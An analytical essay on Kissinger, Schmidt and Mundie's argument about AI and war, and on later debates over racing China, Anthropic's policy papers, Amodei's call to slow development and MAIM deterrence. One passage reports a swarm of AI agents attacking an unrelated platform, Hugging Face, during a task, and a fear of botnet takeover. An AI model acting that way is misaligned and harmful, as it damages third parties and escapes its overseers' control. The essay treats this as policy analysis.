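# Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie's "War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"

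## The essay, its authors and its argument

*War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is an essay by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie about how artificial intelligence may affect war, diplomacy and the nation-state. *Foreign Affairs*, an American journal of international relations, published it in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death. The text comes from their book *Genesis* (2024), mainly the chapter on security. They worry most that rivalry over AI will frighten governments into putting speed and secrecy ahead of safety. They also ask whether machines could be relied on to stop a war at the right time, and whether states will remain the main units of politics.

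Kissinger served Presidents Nixon and Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state. Before that he taught at Harvard, and he made his name in 1957 with a book on nuclear weapons. Schmidt had been chief executive of Google, Mundie chief research and strategy officer at Microsoft. Kissinger came to AI at ninety-five, with an article in The Atlantic in 2018, and followed it with *The Age of AI* (2021), which he wrote with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. By May 2023 he wanted to warn the world about AI as he had once warned it about nuclear weapons, though he called it a "totally new problem", as Bove (2023) reported in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers of A.I.*

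It is hard to say how much of *Genesis*, Kissinger's last book, is his own. Losey's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book* (2025) relays Schmidt's account that Kissinger led the writing and editing and finished the last chapter in the week before he died on 29 November 2023. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Schmidt and Mundie completed the manuscript after his death, at his dying request. The title page adds "with Eleanor Runde". In his foreword, the historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, attributes the book's optimism to Schmidt and Mundie and its warnings to Kissinger. Schmidt, however, recalls in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* (2025) that Kissinger shared the optimism.

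The essay's warnings rest on the old idea of a balance of power, an order in which no state is strong enough to dominate the others. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an appraisal of Kissinger's legacy, describes a diplomacy that relied on restraint and a favourable balance of this kind. States have struggled for so long to keep any one of them from dominating the rest that the authors compare the effort to a law of nature, and they think AI could end it. If some states adopted the most advanced AI much faster than others, the rough equality that holds the system together would disappear.

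Fear could do damage well before such a gap opened. In a security dilemma, what one state does to make itself safer makes its rival less safe, so both arm even if neither wants war. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, an article on the 2021 book, notes that historians have traced the First World War to strategic uncertainty of this sort, hardened by rival blocs. In the essay, the dilemma is "existential" because of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. The authors define it more loosely, as an AI more intelligent than a human. But their argument depends on an AI that would let its owner disarm everyone else, and a machine slightly cleverer than a person would not obviously do that.

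### The first holder and its rivals

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie reason that if one government got superintelligence first, it might logically want, first of all, to make sure that nobody else got it. It would also assume that its rival, with the same doubts and stakes, was considering a similar move. Neither could then safely wait to see whether the other had good intentions.

War is one way to act on that wish, but the authors dwell on sabotage. Their model is Stuxnet, the computer worm that came to light in 2010 and may have ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. An AI agent could do the same to a rival's AI programme and hide its own traces, so that the other side's scientists wasted their time hunting for faults. It could also flood the rival's media with invented horrors about AI until the public there turned against further research. (In 2025 other writers built a theory of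 deterrence on this expectation of sabotage, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.)

The reasoning about mutual suspicion holds if its premises do, but the premises get less attention. The authors assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and that the advantage would last long enough to use. Stuxnet is weak support for either assumption, since it damaged machines in one plant and slowed a programme that went on enriching uranium afterwards. In a passage of the book that Losey quotes, the authors predict that "there will not be just one supreme AI" but several superior intelligences, which might hold each other in check. That prediction fits poorly with the idea of a single winner, and it is missing from the essay. If it is right, the rush to shut out rivals looks more like a mistake about what being first would bring.

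### A lead that nobody can measure

The essay's best-argued pages explain why no government could be sure how its AI compared with its rivals'. The authors report that developers already train the largest models on networks cut off from the internet, and that some executives expect the work to move into bunkers with their own nuclear reactors. Companies and countries may "go dark" and stop publishing research. Some might publish false research, using AI to help make it convincing.

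They offer the precedent of Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on atomic fission. He concluded, correctly, that the United States was building a bomb. The secrecy gave away the programme's existence but not how far along it was. That partial knowledge is probably the worst kind for a nervous rival, so the example supports the argument rather well.

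Even full access to a rival's laboratory might not reveal which country is ahead. A model's size is a poor guide, because many small models working together may do what one large model cannot. The authors compare them to drones that cannot sink an aircraft carrier but can put it out of action. AI is also part of many technologies, and a lead in one does not necessarily carry over to another. Progress is uneven too, so a country that seems to be a year ahead could lose its lead because of a single theoretical breakthrough elsewhere.

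Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie then turn to the psychology of leaders. People who cannot trust their intelligence reports will assume the worst, and any country at the frontier would then calculate that it is better "to prioritize speed and secrecy over safety". Leaders might come to believe there is no second place, and deploy AI too early in the hope of deterring others.

The essay asserts this last step without arguing for it. Uncertainty can also be a reason for patience. If an apparent advantage may be illusory, as the authors say, a leader who understood this would have less reason to run risks for it. The conclusion follows only for leaders who do not see this or dare not act on it. That may well describe most leaders, but the essay gives no example of a government that cut corners on safety for this reason, and does not say which precautions would be dropped first. The authors also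 give no example to support their claim that leaders are "no doubt" already deciding on the assumption that rivals are watching or deceiving them.

Ferguson (2026) offers some later support in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. He judges that press reports of AI transforming the American air campaign against Iran almost certainly exaggerate what AI contributed, but almost certainly frighten America's adversaries anyway. This is the essay's mechanism on a small scale, since adversaries fear AI's reputation rather than what it has actually done. However, Ferguson is inferring this effect, and he cites no adversary who changed course after reading the reports.

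### War without pain

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie then turn to warfare. They write that for most of history each side knew its enemy's position and abilities fairly well, which allowed both to limit the killing, and that speed and mobility decided who won. Their main example is the fall of Constantinople. In 1452 a Hungarian engineer offered a giant cannon to the emperor Constantine XI, who turned him down. The engineer then went to the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II with a design that 60 oxen and 400 men could move, and the walls that had stood for a thousand years gave way in 55 days. The authors trace the same pattern through Napoleon, the Prussian railway generals and the German blitzkrieg to drones.

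The story is good, but it is an odd illustration of an age when capabilities were plain to see, because the ruler in it misjudged what an enemy could do.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie argue that AI adds coordination and accuracy. Swarms of drones would split up and re-form at will, AI-guided beam weapons would try to burn out their circuits, and cyber defence might at last keep pace with cyber attack. Once anyone can hit anything, they argue, the useful question about a rival is what it intends, and they see the nuclear age as an early example of this. There are two reasons to doubt the claim. First, nuclear rivals could read each other's intentions partly because they worked to make that possible. A Hoover Institution essay on Kissinger and AI recounts how Washington and Moscow worked to limit their weapons and created as much transparency as they could. Second, what an enemy can do is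 still an urgent question on actual battlefields. Writing in Foreign Affairs earlier that autumn, Schmidt and the retired general Mark Milley described two armies in Ukraine racing for technology to counter each other's latest devices.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie also suggest that AI could replace people in combat and make war "less deadly but potentially no less decisive". Machines would fight machines over data centres, and a side would surrender when its technological shield failed. The blog Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024), otherwise critical of *Genesis*, singles out the part on future war as clear and new because it suggests that armies may stop targeting people who no longer affect the result. Yet a few paragraphs earlier in the essay, the three authors expect machines to kill humans with great precision and "limitless impact", and they do not explain what would stop machines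 from using that precision against people.

Ferguson does not think AI will make war less deadly. He is arguing against techno-optimists, particularly the investor Marc Andreessen, who claims that AI will sharply reduce deaths in war. Ferguson does not address the essay, and he thinks well of the book, but his evidence applies to the essay too. He writes that death rates at the front in Ukraine are exceptionally high by historical standards, that AI has made drones more lethal, and that Russia attacks civilians as readily as before. He also quotes a Financial Times report that American forces in Iran struck more than 2,000 targets in four days with the help of Palantir's Maven targeting system and Anthropic's Claude model. The report cites the bombing of a girls' primary school in Minab as an example of the lethal risks. Ferguson expects accurate weapons to raise military deaths. He also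 expects commanders with AI advisers to sacrifice their own soldiers more readily, much as chess programs give up pieces that a grandmaster would keep.

Ferguson prints no casualty figures, and artillery, mines and hand-flown drones also kill in Ukraine, so AI's share of the deaths is unclear. The Iranian case is weaker still, because he thinks the reports overstate AI's part in it. The essay's hope also concerns a later stage, when machines have replaced soldiers instead of helping to find them. There is reason to doubt that wars between equals will reach that stage. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), a historical study in the Texas National Security Review, finds that when two technologically matched sides fight for survival, each escalates in response to the other until only large numbers of people can decide the war. The evidence so far favours the pessimists, at least for wars in which both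 sides still have people to send.

The most striking part of the essay is about how wars fought with AI would end. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie argue that battles have always stopped when one side could no longer bear the pain, and that leaders have held back because they knew their own weakness. They ask what would restrain a machine, which feels no pain. They imagine a chess program that has not been told how the game ends and plays on to the last pawn.

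The image unintentionally shows that the program's trouble is a missing rule, which a programmer could supply. Chess engines feel nothing, yet they resign or accept draws when their designers program them to. So the danger lies in what people ask a machine to do, and in whether they can still call it off, more than in its inability to feel. If human leaders keep command, their pain can still influence the decision to stop. The worry is stronger in the case the authors raise near the beginning, where AI acts as a practically independent power. It is also somewhat ironic, since they open by praising AI as immune to fear and therefore capable of objectivity in strategy.

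### Companies, tribes and machine mediators

So far the actors have been states, but the authors doubt that states will stay in charge. The sovereign nation-state dates only from the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties that ended Europe's wars of religion in the mid-seventeenth century, and nothing guarantees that it will last. AI might strengthen governments and preserve the present order, or produce a new balance among states that have it. But the companies that own AI might also gain so much economic, political and even military power that they take over the work of governments, alone or in alliances, with digital networks as their territory. Or AI might spread through open-source release, which lets anyone run and alter a model. Small groups could then defend and provide for themselves without a state. Some might form around religion, since the major faiths have lasted longer and grown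 larger than any country in history.

The essay's turn to religion is less surprising given Schmidt's story, relayed by Losey, of how Kissinger first grasped the power of AI. Kissinger asked to try the latest models from Anthropic, the AI company Dario Amodei runs. Amodei told him to come up with a prompt. Kissinger asked for the design of a new religion that would spread rapidly, and the answer astonished him.

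Still, the authors list possibilities in these pages and argue for few of them. They do identify a real strain on governments, which promote their national champions abroad while their citizens distrust the same firms at home. But they do not explain how a company would acquire the means to coerce anyone, or why a state with an army would let it. The scenarios are also hard to reconcile with the earlier pages, where the authors expect the security dilemma to drive the best models into bunkers. Tribes that run their own AI need models that circulate freely. Both could happen, with weaker models in the open and the strongest under guard, but then the guarded models would dominate the world the tribes live in.

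Coleman (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, nonetheless finds the treatment of corporations perhaps the book's most compelling part. It leads him to ask whether firms such as OpenAI, Google and Baidu already count as quasi-sovereign powers, and how any one country could oversee a business that operates across borders. These are fair questions, and they do not depend on the more exotic forecasts.

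The essay ends by discussing peace. The authors hope that AI might consider the interests of the whole globe at once, over a longer span than any politician, and find settlements that people have missed. They discuss the risks more carefully. People might hand over too much once machines had proved the better peacemakers, or lose heart on learning that a solution had existed all along and no human had thought of it. Even so, the authors expect nations to accept a machine's impartiality more easily in security than in science, as a couple in a bitter divorce accepts a mediator.

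A couple can agree on a mediator whom neither of them built, but the essay does not explain where two hostile powers would find an AI that both regard as neutral. Earlier, it describes AI as a master of forgery and psychological manipulation. *Genesis* goes further than the essay. Its authors want AI to work on security before new threats multiply, and believe that only AI can manage some of the risks of AI. Elsewhere in the book, according to The Washington Times, they warn against relying on machines to tame themselves. These views are compatible if people first learn to give machines reliable values, but then an AI mediator would arrive too late to help with that problem.

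### What reviewers made of the book

Reviews of the book *Genesis* are easier to find than replies to the essay, and the trade press was unenthusiastic. Publishers Weekly's *Genesis* (2024) criticized the book for offering "precious little in the way of evidence", lurching between dystopia and utopia, and giving advice too vague to follow. Library Journal's *Genesis* found no persuasive argument for the claim that AI is unstoppable and will soon exceed most people's understanding. Kirkus Reviews' *Genesis* (2024) summed up the book as "Astute if often oddball insights."

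The reviewer at Bayesian Investor, who takes the risks of AI seriously, was impatient for other reasons. He found the prose alien and the warnings so abstract that he could not tell whether the authors thought human extinction worse than the end of democracy. He also found the account of current AI several years out of date, which he attributed partly to the year between Kissinger's death and publication. *Book review* singles out a sentence about the "days leading up to" the first superintelligence as suspicious, because it implies that superintelligence will arrive on a particular date. That objection applies directly to the essay, because if superintelligence comes by degrees, there is no clear moment when the first holder knows it has it.

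Publishers Weekly's complaint that Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie neglected AI's limitations has weakened with time. By June 2026 Ferguson was writing that Claude was better at coding than almost everyone and that one forecasting system seemed to match the best human forecasters. The charge of thin evidence has held up better, because it concerns how states and armies behave. The essay relies on a handful of historical anecdotes, which support its pages on secrecy but barely support those on tribes and mediators.

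Defenders of *Genesis* tend to value the book for its seriousness and for who wrote it. Losey recommends it as a warning that also offers some hope. The New York Journal of Books review praises its insistence that developers align AI with human values. In his foreword, Ferguson says the passage on the AI arms race struck him most. Even the Bayesian Investor reviewer calls the book somewhat important, reasoning that generals and politicians who would ignore a computer scientist may listen to Kissinger.

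### What the essay asks for

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie want the objectivity of machines to leave room for human judgement, which they consider essential to the responsible use of force. They call the wish to win the AI race partly understandable, and say that governments "could not be blamed" for acting on suspicion. The word "China" does not appear in the essay. They propose no treaty, no limit on any kind of system and no means of inspection.

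In May 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted Kissinger as saying that powers like China and America had historically ended in military confrontation, but that nuclear weapons and AI made this case different. The book proposes more than the essay does. As Reiss (2025) notes in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, the book suggests a supranational body to license AI facilities and a joint protocol between Washington and Beijing. Thirteen months before it ran the essay, Foreign Affairs had published Kissinger and Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), which proposed talks between the two countries.

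## The case for staying ahead of China, and for deterrence

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie feared what governments might do to be first in AI. Many people in American AI policy agree that being first could settle the balance of power, and conclude that the United States should be first. They address the same question as the essay but don't respond to it directly. They think that an authoritarian government with the best AI would be worse than a dangerous race. They also think that a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because a country that is well ahead can slow down without falling behind.

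### Racing as policy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest early version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay he put online in June 2024. He expected AI to be doing the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and thought that large numbers of automated researchers could then make a decade of progress in a year or less. A lead of a year or two at that point might matter as much as the American-led coalition's decades-long technological lead over Iraq in 1991. So he wanted the US government to take charge of AI development and the laboratories to keep out Chinese spies. He also wanted America to have enough of a lead that it could give up part of it for safety when the work became most dangerous.

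Aschenbrenner accepts the essay's most doubtful premise, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, but he at least explains how this could happen. He disagrees with Kissinger about the balance of power, since he thinks the world would be safer if one democracy were strong enough to dominate it. He would also dispute the essay's tendency to treat secrecy, like speed, as a threat to safety, because a spy who stole the best model would erase the lead that was supposed to leave time for safety work.

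The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, went further in November 2024, the month the essay appeared. It recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across all mental tasks. The recommendation does not address the essay's concern about what a frightened rival would do on noticing such a programme. The Manhattan Project analogy also gives the proposal little support, because Flyorov inferred the project's existence three years before it produced a bomb, and the American monopoly lasted only four years after that.

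The Trump administration has adopted the aim of a Manhattan Project for AI, though it has not built one. In its legislative framework of March 2026, which Ferguson quotes, it asked Congress to stop state laws from obstructing a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". Leading the Future, a political action committee with more than $125 million, warns that AI rules would let China pull ahead. In May, Trump postponed an executive order that would have let developers submit advanced models for federal review before release. He told reporters that "we're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a weaker order, under which the government asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release.

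The essay gave no example of a government that relaxed its precautions because of a rival. This case is a mild example, since the review was voluntary and the delay lasted twelve days. In the essay, though, leaders cut corners because they cannot tell who is ahead, whereas Trump was sure that America was ahead and gave its lead as his reason for not slowing down. That is some evidence against the view that a lead makes a government more cautious.

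### Anthropic's margin

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the most careful recent version of the argument. It sketches two futures. In one, Washington tightens export controls on advanced chips, and democracies hold a lead of 12 to 24 months in the most capable models. In the other, Washington doesn't tighten the controls, and Chinese labs catch up or even pull ahead.

Anthropic fears a Chinese lead partly because authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and punishment, and AI may remove that limit. It also gives a military reason, which is that a government could deploy a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". Its example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese lab had built that model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it against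 American infrastructure.

Anthropic sees chips as the way to keep the lead because it thinks an advantage in computing power compounds. A lab with more chips can run more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and the resulting models then help to build their successors. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It says Chinese labs stay close anyway by exploiting loopholes in the export controls and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Two months later, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company was again asking for tighter controls and warning that distillation was closing the gap fast.

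Anthropic would reject the essay's claim that nobody can measure a lead, at least in hardware. A government can roughly count chips. But chips are an input, and the same paper puts the American lead in models at several months or more and calls such estimates "necessarily uncertain". A huge gap in chips and a small, uncertain gap in models is fairly close to what the essay described.

The essay and Anthropic agree almost entirely on the danger of a close race. Anthropic expects that neck-and-neck companies would skip "prudent pre-deployment safety measures" and that governments would hesitate to regulate "for fear of falling behind". Its remedy is to widen the gap until the leader no longer has that fear.

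This leaves out how the follower would react. A two-year lead large enough to let Washington relax would also alarm Beijing, which is the security dilemma again. Anthropic argues that talks with China on safety would go best while America holds a large advantage, but does not explain why a government that America is deliberately holding back would want to help. In a discouraging first reaction, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that it had not advocated dialogue. A Chinese state newspaper would probably attack any call for export controls, so the article is only slight evidence of how Beijing sees the matter.

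Anthropic's evidence on Chinese safety practice is better, but it supports a narrower point. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. An American government test found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of talking a model out of its safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese labs also often release open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. These are good reasons to prefer that such labs not lead, but they don't show that falling further behind would make the labs more careful, and it might well make them less careful.

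Anthropic also dislikes the word "race", on the ground that the contest has no finish line. I suspect few readers will quarrel with that.

 But if nobody ever wins, America has to keep its margin indefinitely, and there is never an obvious moment to spend it.

### Spending the lead

At the start of 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought even a substantial slowdown in AI development was untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. In September he decided it was time to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make models more capable.

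Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as badly misaligned could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He compared slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he thought current models are good enough to learn from, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

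His plan would place outside evaluators inside each leading company, with access like an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The United States would also try to coordinate with China, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing. He had changed his mind about the pace of progress, but not about China. He believed the plan was possible without giving up the American lead, and he kept the export controls in it when he restated it in November.

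Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin, a former Treasury official, doubted that agreement would be enough. He saw a prisoner's dilemma in which each company would prefer that they all slow down, but none will go first without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell after the call. A two-year lead over China does not help with the dilemma, because the rival each company fears most is another American company.

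Washington preferred a gentler remedy, a one-page White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as an instruction to press ahead and police themselves. The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Amodei signed it and called it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". That same week Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite Xi summit progress* (2026) reported, although the White House had recently set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting incidents.

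In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then asked for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and give the government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still opposed a pause, since "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He admitted that there is a tension in Anthropic's whole strategy, because a company sets the best example when it is in front, but its lead speeds everyone up.

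Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" in December 2026 that Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was trying to get rules written for its own benefit. Karpf (2026), a critic with quite different politics, had raised a related suspicion in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf welcomed the idea that regulation could change the industry's incentives, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and asked why the industry should police itself.

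The suspicion is reasonable. Audits are least burdensome for a company that already hosts auditors, and a firm in first place stands to gain from a rule that keeps everyone where they are. But a speed limit restricts the leader first, and Altman and Musk, who had the most to lose from entrenching Anthropic, both welcomed the September call. Amodei's motives matter for deciding who should write the rules, but not for judging whether AI that builds its own successors is dangerous. On the question of who should write the rules, Karpf's objection is the more useful of the two because it leaves room for someone else to do it.

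### Schmidt turns sabotage into a deterrent

Within weeks of the essay's publication, Eric Schmidt put his name to *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which urged the United States to start "working very hard with allies to secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. The essay had not said which side should lead. By calling for a democratic lead, the paper placed Schmidt fairly close to the position Anthropic would take in 2026.

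Schmidt qualified this view in his next paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They agreed that America should compete, but thought that openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke the attacks the essay had imagined. They proposed a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

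The argument for deterrence is that when a state is close to building an AI powerful enough to dominate other states, its rivals have reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They would be at that state's mercy if it kept control of the AI, and might face the same catastrophe as everyone else if it lost control. They probably can stop the project, because large data centres are fragile and depend on outside power. A government that understands this will not try to build such an AI. A bid for dominance should therefore trigger a response, and the clearest sign of one would be a project that hands AI research over to AI and lets it run at full speed.

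Rivals would begin with espionage to learn what the project was doing. They might then turn to covert sabotage, with insiders or hackers spoiling a training run. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply would come next, followed by physical strikes, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of lesser measures will make strikes unnecessary. The step beyond that is a wider conflict, in which states threaten things unrelated to AI.

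To keep this stable, the three want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate. They want data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would not kill thousands of people. They also want enough transparency that each side can tell a bid for dominance from a company training a better chatbot.

Besides deterrence, the strategy includes nonproliferation and competitiveness. For nonproliferation, governments would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, and requiring safeguards in models. To stay competitive, America would make more of its own chips, partly because it relies heavily on Taiwan for them, and buy more drones for its armed forces.

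These parts are hard to reconcile. Security that keeps thieves from a model's weights also keeps out some of the spies and saboteurs MAIM depends on. And a lead of 12 to 24 months, while AI is speeding up its own development, might look to Beijing like the bid that is supposed to trigger an attack.

### Whether the deterrent would deter

MAIM's weakest point is that it requires states to be able to watch each other's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents allow. Schmidt could not easily dispute this, because four months before *Superintelligence Strategy*, he, Kissinger and Mundie had argued in the essay that nobody can reliably measure a rival's progress. If so, a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

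A state will also find it hard to deter others from crossing a red line if it cannot say where that line is. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI takes over AI research gradually. Anthropic's models already do a good part of that work under human supervision, and no government has announced what share would lead it to resort to sabotage, such as cutting cables.

Within about a week, three analysts at RAND, a policy research organisation, responded with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). The paper describes MAIM as an analogue of nuclear deterrence in which rivals answer a bid for dominance with "preventive sabotage". Prevention makes MAIM very different from mutual assured destruction, which requires a state to strike back after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a state must strike first, based on an intelligence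 estimate, against a country that may have nuclear weapons and will probably deny seeking dominance.

A harsher critique, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, and that its uncertainty invites miscalculation. "Never" is probably too strong, but a simple calculation shows why deterrence would be difficult. Suppose a state would gain V from a successful bid for superintelligence and lose C if its bid were sabotaged, and rivals detect and stop bids with probability p. The state holds back only if pC is greater than (1 − p)V. If V is nine times C, rivals must stop more than nine bids in ten. Nuclear deterrence can work with a low p because C is the destruction of the country. Under MAIM, C may be little more than a wrecked data centre and a lost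 year, while V is enormous on the assumptions that make anyone want MAIM.

A state could raise C by threatening something worse than sabotage, but that would be an escalation towards war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars, and it treats MAIM as the best-known attempt to deal with that danger.

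In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage without responding, and that capable states would probably threaten sabotage even if no one had written a theory about it. For them, the practical question is whether the right stabilising measures can make that impulse less dangerous.

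This is a good answer to anyone who thinks there would be no sabotage without MAIM. It is weaker on observation, because wanting to stop a rival does not help a state see what the rival is doing. The measures that would help are agreed thresholds, advance warning of how each side would respond, and some view into each other's data centres. Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate all of these, so MAIM would need a fair amount of arms control even though it is designed for rivals who do not trust each other.

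## The case for restraint and agreement with China

In the last months of his life, at age 100, Kissinger was working to start US–China talks on limiting AI arms, according to the Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025). Others have since argued for an agreement, some because they think nuclear history shows that rivals can reach one, and some because they think a race would be a mistake even for the country that won.

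### Islands of shared interest

Kissinger wrote *The Path to AI Arms Control* with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official. Their main lesson from the Cold War is that even deadly rivals have "islands of shared interests". Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Each also wanted the other to guard its weapons well, since a terrorist who stole one in either country could use it against both. The two governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere while each was still trying to gain superiority. They signed treaties limiting missiles later, when neither could attack without being destroyed itself.

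Kissinger and Allison are much less hopeful about stopping AI altogether. In their view, Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI and Gary Marcus's idea of a global governing body all repeat proposals that failed in the nuclear age because leading states would have had to give up some of their sovereignty. They write that no great power has ever passed up a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. The nearest exception came in 1969, when Kissinger was national security adviser and Nixon renounced biological weapons. But America could still rely on its nuclear arsenal, and superintelligence worries governments partly because it might defeat that arsenal.

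They also explain why AI is a harder problem than the bomb. Private companies are building it, and will give too little weight to national interests. Much of it consists of software and ideas, which inspectors can't count as they could missiles. And AI is advancing too fast for negotiations that take decades, so governments need to agree on limits before they build AI into their defences.

Their proposal starts with a private meeting between Biden and Xi, perhaps right after the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco in November 2023. Each would say how he saw the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. An unofficial group of American and Chinese scientists and other experts would advise them. In the United States, a bipartisan commission would propose mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before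 a company releases a model. Formal negotiations would come later, along with an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

The early steps fit Kissinger and Allison's reading of history better than the agency does. IAEA inspectors can find and measure nuclear material, but the two men had just explained that AI involves little that is as tangible.

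The first official result was also modest. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this their first substantive joint statement on AI's security risks. Unofficial talks have lasted. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says Brookings' own dialogue with Chinese experts survived because of mutual interest rather than mutual trust, which is roughly what Kissinger and Allison would have predicted.

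### What Schmidt and Mundie would ask of Beijing

According to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024), the book *Genesis* also argues that Washington must negotiate with Beijing about AI's risks, as it kept negotiating with Moscow about nuclear weapons.

At a Harvard forum on 18 November 2024, Schmidt and Allison suggested limits that the United States and China might both accept: people should make the decisions about using weapons, and AI that can improve itself should stay under strict human control. They thought the most obvious first step was a ban on weapons that attack without human approval. Yet at the same forum they urged countries to rebuild their defences around autonomous systems, with Ukraine's drones as the model. The two aims are compatible if a person approves each attack, but that is hard to guarantee when jamming cuts a drone off from its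 operator. The limit on self-improving AI matters more to the essay's argument. Like MAIM's red line, it requires someone to specify how much AI research AI may do.

A year later, Schmidt was more worried about AI spreading. Great powers once agreed to restrict exports of enriched uranium and plutonium, Schmidt wrote in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, but "there is no equivalent mechanism" for AI. He had in mind open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1. America's export controls on chips are a partial equivalent. They make it harder to train a powerful model, but do nothing about one that is already on the internet. (Schmidt discloses in the essay that he has invested in Anthropic, which does not publish the weights of its Claude models.)

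Keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists is probably the shared interest that requires the least of either side. It was also the stated purpose of the talks Washington planned with Beijing in May 2026, though Semafor reported that some people expected a dialogue to backfire.

Mundie has the most elaborate plan, which he worked out in conversation with the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, Friedman expects AI to end up in almost everything the two countries sell each other, and asks whether an American would accept a Chinese artificial hip that constantly collects data about its owner's body. Mundie proposes building a "trust adjudicator" into every AI system to check each action before the system carries it out. It would apply each country's written laws and, where no law covered the action, widely shared moral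 beliefs. Mundie and some colleagues had already used 200 fables from two countries to teach a language model some basic moral reasoning, and he thought the results promising. Three joint working groups would handle the technology, the law and the diplomacy, and other countries would have to comply if they wanted to trade with the participating countries.

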